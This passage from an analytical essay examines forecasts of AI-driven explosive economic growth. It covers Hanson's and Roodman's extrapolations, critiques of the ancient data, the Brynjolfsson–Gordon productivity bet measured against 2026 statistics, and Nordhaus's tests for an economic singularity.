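Output would then double every 9 to 16 days.

Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive from how much each earlier mode grew before it ended. Farming dominated from 4856 BCE to 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings. If industry also lasts 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, it ends in 2067. Hunting's 8.9 doublings give about 2075, and the 16 doublings of animal brains give about 2120. But he also measured how much each mode multiplied total world output. By that measure industry had already outgrown both farming and hunting, so the new mode should have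 arrived in 1976 or 1996.

The speed depends on similar choices. Hanson got almost as good a fit by simply adding four exponential terms, the latest of which doubles every 15 years. With that version, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years, and the change could come anywhere between 1963 and 2162. His earlier forecasts also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted in June 1998, he expected a faster mode "within the next 50 years or so". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an article published the same month, he used a model of investment and put the change about a century and a half away.

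Hanson later stated the result more cautiously, which suits the evidence better. In May 2000 he wrote that it seemed "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the December version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode might appear in that time, with a doubling time measured in days.

He also tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900. The four-term version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The three-mode version forecast only a 22-fold rise, because it placed the industrial changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. But both tests concern growth within the industrial mode, so they provide little evidence about his forecast of a new mode.

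### Why Hanson expected machine minds

The extrapolation doesn't identify what would cause the next speedup. Hanson reasoned that a new growth mode begins as a small part of the economy that is already growing fast, and speeds up the whole economy once it is large enough. For example, the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In 2000 the obvious candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Hanson cited forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil that computers would be able to replace most human labour around the mid-2020s.

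This mechanism supports a large acceleration, but it does not clearly support output doubling every two weeks. Hanson calculated in a separate paper, quoted by a reader on his blog Overcoming Bias, that machine intelligence would raise world growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, doubling output every 18 months. That is at least 30 times slower than the extrapolation, although Hanson thought much faster growth was possible.

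The same reader complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most people who heard it will die before they can check it. People watching ordinary growth figures would also get little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

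### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, started in 10,000 BCE, when he put world output at $1.6 billion, or $400 a year for each of four million people. His series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Roughly, his model is

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^B + \delta + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the growth rate of output $Y$. On the right, $s$ measures how much investment raises growth, $\delta$ is a small steady loss or gain, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. Without the shocks, growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and hyperbolic if $B$ is above zero. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, in his technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. At that value, each doubling of output raises the part of the growth rate that depends on size by about 46%.

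The shocks have lasting effects because they change the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one of 20 runs, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinity in the model is about 1 in $10^{69}$. That figure assumes the model is right, so it doesn't show how confident anyone should be about the real economy.

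Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. He found it so hard to avoid because, in his model, output is invested in better technology as well as in more workers, machines and education. Suppose an economy has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Investment then adds one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. If investment grows in proportion to output, it next adds four units to each input, which brings each input to 6 and output to 36. Output has then grown 4-fold in the first step and 9-fold in the second. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate regardless of investment.

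### Growth slower than the model predicts

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1960, output has been at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would come in random order. Instead, growth sped up more suddenly in the Industrial Revolution than a hyperbola with ordinary shocks would suggest, and has been slower and steadier in the past half century.

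Growth has stayed slow since Roodman's data end. Without shocks or the small $\delta$ term, the growth rate in such a model is 1 divided by the product of $B$ and the number of years left until output becomes infinite. If that happens in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% a year in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, and output should have risen by about two thirds in between. It actually rose by roughly a fifth. The pandemic caused some of this shortfall, but a forecast that growth would stay at its 2000 to 2019 average would have been much closer, with a rise of 29%.

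The predicted date of infinite output has also moved later. Roodman's method gives a median of 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019, so the predicted date was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

The date also changes with the choice of data and method. De Long's series up to 2000 gives 2022, and a plain hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, give or take ten years, based on population, output and financial indices. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds implied dates from 1700 to about 2100, depending on which centuries one extrapolates.

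Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or collapse, not as something he literally expects. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output exploded and then fell almost to zero. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. His colleague Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, restates the forecast as an even chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043, which people could check against actual growth.

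### Guesswork before 1500

Nobody measured world output in the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked for the source of the figures Kremer had used for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they came from a single speculative paragraph in an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, published decades earlier. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

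De Long's output series starts from Kremer's population figures. Angus Maddison, whose estimates Roodman used for income, also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). The two series therefore can't be used to check each other's population figures. Their separate income estimates can disagree even about whether income rose or fell. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per head falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates but rises from $404 to $494 by De Long's method.

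One of Hanson's replacement figures, half a million people in 750,000 BCE, is also doubtful. Roodman checked its source and found that the area and population density stated there multiply to 9.65 million.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found very little evidence that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before that. When he fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, $B$ came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady growth. He thinks a single change in the growth rate fits the record at least as well as a hyperbola spanning thousands of years.

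In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano showed how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have increased 13,000-fold before the year 1, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase before the year 1, which is much more plausible. Christiano agreed that the data might therefore provide almost no evidence about whether growth accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

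He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because a model with three exponentials has more numbers to adjust and, in his view, poorly fits the more reliable data since 1500. Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial societies differ so much in their energy sources, education and institutions that a change in how they grow is plausible. He also doubted that a slow transition between them would follow a neat curve.

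Roodman had tested how errors in the old data would affect his forecast. He raised or lowered the earliest values by a factor of about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. A consistent exaggeration would therefore matter little, but separate errors in separate centuries could still hide a flat stretch followed by a jump. As I read this exchange, the firm evidence for acceleration comes mostly from one event, the Industrial Revolution, which is too little to determine a curve.

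Even modern data fit more than one pattern. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but only 1% after 50 years. Philippon (2022) had earlier found in *Additive Growth*, looking at the distant past, that the size of the yearly gain occasionally changes. If this is right, growth rates fall slowly between these changes, so even a forecast of steady percentage growth may be too high.

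### Two transitions to learn from

Hanson's forecast also rests on only two transitions between three modes of output, a weakness that better data would not remove. Growth sped up by factors of 246 and 144 in those transitions. If the logarithms of such speedups follow a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from under an hour to about 12 years. The upper end is longer than the doubling time of the industrial mode. Adding the earlier transition from growth in animal brain size to hunting narrows the interval to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from brain size, which Hanson admits isn't directly comparable with world output.

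Hanson's forecast of a dramatic change doesn't need that precision. He points out that even if the next growth mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for 20 doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in 40 years, with output about a million times larger. Garfinkel agrees that someone who accepts that growth rises in steps, and knows only that it has jumped twice, should think at least one more jump more likely than not.

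That claim is about whether growth will ever jump again, and it is little help in forecasting this century. Two jumps in two million years make another one soon very unlikely if we count in years, but another is already due if we count in doublings of output. Christiano prefers to count in doublings, which makes sense if each doubling gives people more chances to find a faster way to grow. But Hanson's equation doesn't explain how an economy produces its next growth mode. Roodman objects that, taken literally, the equation implies the seeds of every later revolution were already growing two million years ago.

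### Growth that can't last ten thousand years

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made an argument that needs no ancient data. In his 2021 essay "This Can't Go On", he supposed that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years:

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

The galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concluded that growth can't continue at its present rate for even ten thousand years, a short time compared with how long people have existed. Economic value can grow faster than the amount of matter used, since people also pay for designs and experiences, but it is hard to imagine anyone getting more value from a single atom than from everything the world now produces.

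This is a good reason not to treat the growth of the past two centuries as normal. It gives no reason to expect that the next change will be an acceleration, because growth could also fade or end in a collapse, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Nor does it show that the change will come soon, since 2% growth could continue for thousands of years before reaching this limit. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, leaves open whether the modern speedup was part of a continuous acceleration or the start of a new mode.

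The limit also applies to any faster growth. Multiplying output by $3 \times 10^{70}$ takes about 234 doublings, and at one doubling every two weeks, output would grow that much in nine years.

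## The Second Machine Age and the bet on American productivity

Hanson's and Roodman's forecasts may take decades to succeed or fail, but Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon picked a question they could settle in ten years. In a San Diego bar in 2020, they bet $400 on American labour productivity, according to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Brynjolfsson said it would grow by more than 1.8% a year until the end of the decade, Gordon said it wouldn't, and the money goes to charity. They had disagreed since before the bet, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already predicted a great boost from computers in *The Second Machine Age*, without putting a number on it.

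### The evidence of 2014

Brynjolfsson and McAfee started with hardware, comparing its progress to the story of a man who asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about four billion grains, roughly the crop of a large field, and the second half takes more than the world has ever grown. They counted 1958 as computing's first square, because American statisticians began listing information technology as a separate kind of investment that year, and assumed a doubling every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, so computers entered the second half of the board in 2006.

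This halfway point, like the bend on a chart of steady growth, depends on an arbitrary choice. If the count started in 1946, when engineers unveiled the early computer ENIAC, the halfway point would fall in 1994.

Their examples of cheaper hardware are more persuasive. In 1996 the American government's ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of its day, cost $55 million. Ten years later Sony's PlayStation 3 matched its 1.8 trillion calculations per second for about $500. The comparison overstates the fall in price, since Sony counted less precise calculations and sold the console at a loss, but the fall was still enormous.

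Digital information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and many people can use it without using it up. The navigation app Waze, for example, makes a live traffic map from the speed and position of its users' phones, so each new driver improves the map for the others. But because Waze is free, most of its value to drivers is missing from GDP and from the productivity figures that Brynjolfsson later bet on.

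Brynjolfsson and McAfee also argued that most inventions combine things that already exist. Google's self-driving car, for example, added sensors, digital maps and fast computers to an ordinary car. They took this theory from the economist Martin Weitzman. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so there are soon more combinations than anyone can try. Progress then depends on how many people are looking for the good ones. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were optimistic because the internet lets far more people look. In one of their cases, NASA asked the public for a better way to forecast solar storms, and a retired radio engineer who had never worked in solar physics supplied one.

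This is good evidence that inventors won't run out of combinations to try. It doesn't show how many are worth having, or that firms will find those faster every year, as an acceleration requires.

### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon still ranked computers below the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, and argued that many of those could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958 and has hardly got faster since. Running water ended the work of carrying water, which no later invention can do again. In 2012 he asked readers whether they would rather keep only what had been invented up to 2002, including laptops and Amazon, or also keep the following decade's inventions but give up running water and indoor toilets. The choice is easy, but it compares ten years of new gadgets with the whole value of plumbing. A fair test of whether progress has slowed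 would compare one decade's inventions with another's.

Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, made a forecast that people can score. He expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow by 1.3% a year in the 25 to 40 years after 2007, and output per head by 0.9%. The two differ because the population was ageing and more adults were leaving the workforce, so that hours worked per person would fall:

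$$\underbrace{0.9}_{\text{output per head}} = \underbrace{1.3}_{\text{output per hour}} - \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{fall in hours per head}}$$

He expected rising inequality to leave income growth of 0.4% for the bottom 99% of Americans. Public debt would subtract another 0.2 points, as governments raised taxes or cut benefits to pay for it. He also expected education to contribute less to growth, because the shares of Americans finishing school and college had stopped rising after doing so for most of the twentieth century.

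Education is the only one of these headwinds, as Gordon called them, that directly slows the growth of output per hour. Ageing, inequality and debt could all turn out as badly as he feared without helping him win the bet. He also did not need innovation to slow further, since he thought it had already slowed in the early 1970s.

### Slow growth and the J-curve

Until 2019 the figures supported Gordon's forecast. Output per hour in American business grew by 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, half the pace of the boom that ended in 2004. That is close to what he forecast for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly than in business.

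Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) listed the pessimistic explanations. The boom might have been a one-time gain from installing computers, or good ideas might be getting harder to develop, and weak investment could make either problem worse. Brynjolfsson himself favoured the explanation that the gains were delayed, as David had for electric motors. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, illustrated how large the eventual gain might be. American firms employed about 3.5 million drivers, out of 122 million private workers outside farming. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the same work, the economy could produce as much as before with 120 million people. Productivity would be 1.7% higher, or 0.17 points a year if the gain were spread over ten years. Raising growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would take several inventions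 of this size at once.

The same three economists then proposed the productivity J-curve, the idea that measured productivity lags while firms build unmeasured assets, then rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It buys software, and for the next two years, ten of the workers redesign procedures and train the others. Their work creates know-how, which statisticians mostly don't count as output.

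| Year | Workers serving customers | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10%, stays there for a year, then jumps by 14% in year 4 and stops growing. The lasting gain is 3%, which is a return on the 20 units of work the firm put into its know-how. The slump and most of the jump appear because measured output leaves out that know-how, so treating the 14% as the firm's new growth rate would be a large error.

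Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the error for American computers and software. By their calculation, true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap grew by about 0.3 points a year, far too little to explain the slowdown after 2004.

The general J-curve story is very hard to refute, because slow growth can mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth can mean that the investment is producing gains. Testing it requires a separate measure of the unseen investment, for example one based on the stock market value of firms that have bought a lot of software, and a stated limit on how long the slump may last. The bet sets a deadline but doesn't clearly test the curve, since if growth falls back before 2030, a supporter can say that a newer generation of AI has started a new slump. McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity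 Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, already describes two overlapping waves. He quotes Rock's view that the gains now appearing probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is too new to affect national statistics.

### One per cent a year would be enough

Under the terms McAfee quotes, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon could point out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. That average is lower than the 1.5% since 2007 mainly because it leaves out 2009, when firms cut jobs faster than output.

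The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, puts growth at 2.2% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That covers six and three quarter years, with three and a quarter to go. To average 1.8% over the whole decade, productivity has to grow from now on by

$$\left(\frac{1.018^{10}}{1.022^{6.75}}\right)^{1/3.25} - 1 \approx 1.0\%$$

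a year. If it merely returns to the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019, the average for the decade will be about 2.0% and Brynjolfsson will win.

The calculation counts the change from late 2019 to early 2020 as the first quarter of growth, but the terms could also mean growth from the level of early 2020, which leaves nine and three-quarter years. In that case, each 1% by which productivity in early 2020 exceeded its late 2019 level would raise the required rate by about 0.3 points. The wording also doesn't exactly match the published series. The Bureau's quarterly figures for nonfarm business include government enterprises such as the Postal Service, whereas its series for private business is annual. Government enterprises are a small part of the total, so the difference would matter only if the result were very close.

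Fourteen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning the bet, in response to the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks too low after the November figures. But productivity grew by less than 1% a year for several years after 2010, and the Bureau may still revise the 2.2% figure.

Revisions have weakened one of Brynjolfsson's claims. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he inferred this from a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The Bureau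 published its first figures for 2025 in March and has since revised them twice.

| Estimate | 2025 average over 2024 average | End of 2025 over end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First official figures, March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Next revision | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The March figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, except for the annual average, which comes from CME Group's *US* summary of the release. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* repeats the next revision. Brynjolfsson's number was close to the first estimate for the end of the year and is now 0.3 or 0.4 points too high. It was still closer than the 1.4% average he compared it with. But the fourth quarter now looks much weaker than it first did. The Bureau initially estimated that business output grew at an annual rate of 2.6%, then lowered its estimate to 1.5% and now to 1.0%.

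### Whether AI caused the pickup

Figures in the November release imply that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from late 2019 to early 2023, no faster than before the pandemic, and by about 2.8% a year since. The pickup followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the timing seems to fit AI as the cause, but growth was fastest in 2024, at 3.2%, and slowed to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of people using AI kept rising.

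Experiments find that AI makes some workers more productive. Brynjolfsson's research on customer service agents found gains of as much as 34%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), though the average was about 15%. At that average, AI would have to spread to nearly another 5% of all working hours each year to add 0.7 percentage points to national growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

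Spending on AI may have raised growth even where using AI has not. The Decoder suggests that the construction of data centres could explain much of the GDP growth Brynjolfsson cited. This spending certainly raises GDP, but by less than the headlines suggest, because imported chips don't count as American output. A $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported equipment adds $4 billion to GDP. It may not raise productivity, however. If building it takes as many hours per dollar of output as the average business does, output per hour doesn't change.

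Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed sceptical case in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Luck finds that output has grown at about the same pace since 2022 as it did from 2013 to 2019, but annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower. Brynjolfsson sees a sign of better technology when fewer workers produce as much. Luck thinks that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let the number fall. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth itself rose, to about 5% a year.

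Luck tested the two explanations by comparing industries. He used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries would cut back on labour after 2022, or where productivity would speed up. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks, even after he accounted for the AI measures. The detailed industry data end in 2024, so this is strong evidence against a large effect of AI up to then, but not afterwards.

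Surplus workers explain less of the productivity growth measured by the bet than of the growth in the years Luck studied. Suppose a firm needs 95 workers in 2021 but keeps 100, and later lets five go. Its output per worker drops and then recovers, so the two changes cancel out over the whole period. Luck's comparison includes only the recovery because it starts when firms still had the extra workers, while the bet starts earlier and includes both changes. The effect of layoffs in the pandemic should also largely cancel out. In spring 2020 restaurants and hotels dismissed millions of low-paid workers, which raised average output per hour without making anyone more productive, but most of those jobs had returned by 2022. Yet output per hour is now almost 5% higher than if it had kept growing by 1.5% a year since 2019. Other changes that began in the pandemic, such as remote work and a wave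 of new businesses, may explain part of this, and so may the older machine learning that Rock credits.

The sceptics also cite the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, gave its latest yearly growth as 0.2%. Luck, using data up to the first quarter of 2026, gave 0.07%, compared with about 2.5% for labour productivity. But this comparison exaggerates how much of the pickup is temporary, because extra capital per worker raises labour productivity but not TFP. If capital grows by 3% a year while hours hardly grow, this adds almost a percentage point to labour productivity growth. The TFP measure is also noisy over a single year.

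Early in 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark about computers, saying that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. That February, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its main projection for the first time. Luck estimates that if the gains due to slower hiring vanish, the American government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

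On balance, this evidence suggests that generative AI contributed little to the growth up to 2024. Nobody has good enough industry data to judge its contribution in 2025 and 2026. McAfee discloses that he, Brynjolfsson and Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps firms adopt AI, which gives them a financial interest in the optimistic answer.

### A return to the average

Gordon still expects the overall effect to be modest, telling Marketplace in March 2025, "It's not going to be a revolution." But in the article that Philenews published, he now predicts that AI will transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years. He compares this with Excel, which in the 1980s destroyed bookkeeping jobs before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts. Disruption on that scale is consistent with modest growth if the changes come slowly or if displaced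 workers move to less productive jobs. His 2014 forecast looks less accurate now than it did before the pandemic. From the end of 2007 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in business grew by about 1.75% a year, which is probably too fast to be consistent with his forecast of 1.3% for the whole economy.

Brynjolfsson can win the bet without anything like a second industrial revolution, because its threshold of 1.8% a year is below the 2.2% that American productivity growth has averaged since 1947. Growth since 2019 has only matched that average. Syverson (2026), one of the economists behind the J-curve, calls the rise from 1.5% to 2.2% substantial but "hardly unprecedented". Ten years at 1.8% would leave output per hour only 3% higher than ten years at 1.5%. In the account of history that Wiblin gave Morris, the Industrial Revolution raised growth three- to tenfold. Tripling 1.5%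 would give 4.5% a year, which would raise output per hour by 55% in a decade instead of 16%.

A win for the optimistic side of the bet would not show that faster growth will last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb's effect on growth faded once the market was full, the dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope improved research itself. All three could look the same in ten years of productivity figures. A modest start also wouldn't rule out a larger effect later, since Watt's steam engine had little visible effect on the British economy until about the 1830s.

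A newer bet comes much closer to testing for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that American GDP per head would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) require the rise to be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At those stakes, betting on fast growth is worthwhile only for someone who thinks its chance is above 20%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call even 4 to 5% growth a year "massive".

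## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, repeated in 2026

A bet on a growth rate can reveal an acceleration only after it has happened. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, looked for other changes that should accompany an acceleration caused by computers. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined a singularity as a boundary after which ever-faster improvements in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. He placed the boundary at the point where growth passes 20% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in a journal article of the same name, Nordhaus (2021).

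### How easily computing replaces other inputs

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. Nordhaus argued that this decline alone is not enough to infer economic growth, because production also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using about 5% more computing per worker, $\sigma$ is roughly 0.5, and their spending on computing falls relative to wages. If they use about 20% more, $\sigma$ is roughly 2, and their spending on computing rises relative to wages.

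Take an economy that makes one product from computing $C$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table keeps labour at 1 and increases computing. The share of income that goes to the owners of computers is in brackets.

| Computing | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
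| 1 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 100 | 1.98 (1%) | 10 (50%) | 30 (91%) |
| 10,000 | 2.00 (0.01%) | 100 (50%) | 2,550 (99%) |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, output can at most double, however cheap computing becomes, because labour is scarce and hard to replace. Growth then falls to the growth rate of labour. When $\sigma$ is 2, computing takes over almost all production and the shortage of labour no longer limits output.

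Growth takes off in the second case because the economy can also use its output to build more computers. Once computing does nearly all the work, output is $AK$, where $K$ is the amount of equipment and $A$ is the output from each unit of it. If the economy invests a fraction $s$ of its output and equipment doesn't wear out, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_A + sA$$

If $A$ grows by 10% a year and $sA$ starts at 10%, output at first grows by 20% a year. $A$ doubles about every seven years, so output growth rises to 30% after seven years and 50% after fourteen. Output growth keeps rising even though the technology improves at a constant rate.

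Nordhaus simulated a milder case, with constant labour, technology that improves by 10% a year and $\sigma$ at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus built this model on one that Herbert Simon had used in 1965. Simon forecast machines that could do any human work, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. According to Nordhaus, Simon went wrong by assuming that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. That assumption rules out the case in which machines take over production.

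### Six tests or seven

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and a seventh from consumer spending. If people spend a rising share of their income on goods that quickly get cheaper, such as computers, total consumption grows more like the output of those industries, while a shift toward services such as haircuts slows its growth. The table gives his results for the United States.

| What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
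|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It moved slightly away from them between 1929 and 2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth declined slightly from 1949 to 2014, averaging 1.3% a year | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a point a year from 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They got cheaper by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
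| Capital, adjusted for quality, grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Its share rose slowly | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Real wages grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Accounts of the paper differ on the number of tests because some leave out consumer spending. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts six predictions, of which the data reject four. Nordhaus's own summary lists seven tests with five negative results, and the two positive results are the same as Hanson's. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists six tests for the journal article, but two are new. These cover whether capital can easily substitute for labour and whether more productivity growth is missing from the official statistics, and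 they replace the tests on wages and the price of capital goods.

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. He extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and estimated that the share would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years. For information capital, the same method gave a date more than a century away. But a straight line leaves out the acceleration he was trying to date, so if his model is right, these dates are probably too late.

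The positive results are also weaker evidence for a singularity than they seem. Nordhaus's model counts only information technology as capital and groups buildings and ordinary machines with labour, but his test uses the income from all capital. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Capital's share therefore fails the test too when it is measured in the way that best fits the model.

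The test on information capital has a similar problem. Information-processing equipment and software made up 5.2% of private capital in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012. Most of the increase in information capital over those years came from research and other intellectual property, which firms can accumulate without replacing workers with computers.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and that their gains from it, such as an airline using its planes better, would appear in their measured productivity. He also made two rough estimates for consumers, but both contain errors. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP, so if statistics missed ten points a year of progress in these products, they would understate national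 productivity growth by 0.25 points, not 0.025 as he wrote. His assumptions about time spent on free internet services imply a value of about $400 billion, or 0.11 points a year, roughly three times his result.

The corrected estimates add up to about a third of a percentage point a year. That would turn the slight decline Nordhaus found in productivity growth into a slight rise, unless the statistics missed as much in earlier decades, as he believed. It is still tiny compared with the rise to 20% that he was looking for.

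### Twelve indicators in July 2026

Nordhaus hoped others would repeat his tests as new data arrived. Brynjolfsson's research group at Stanford now does this in its Transformation Tracker, part of a set of indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched on 10 June. The group uses the Tracker to look for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

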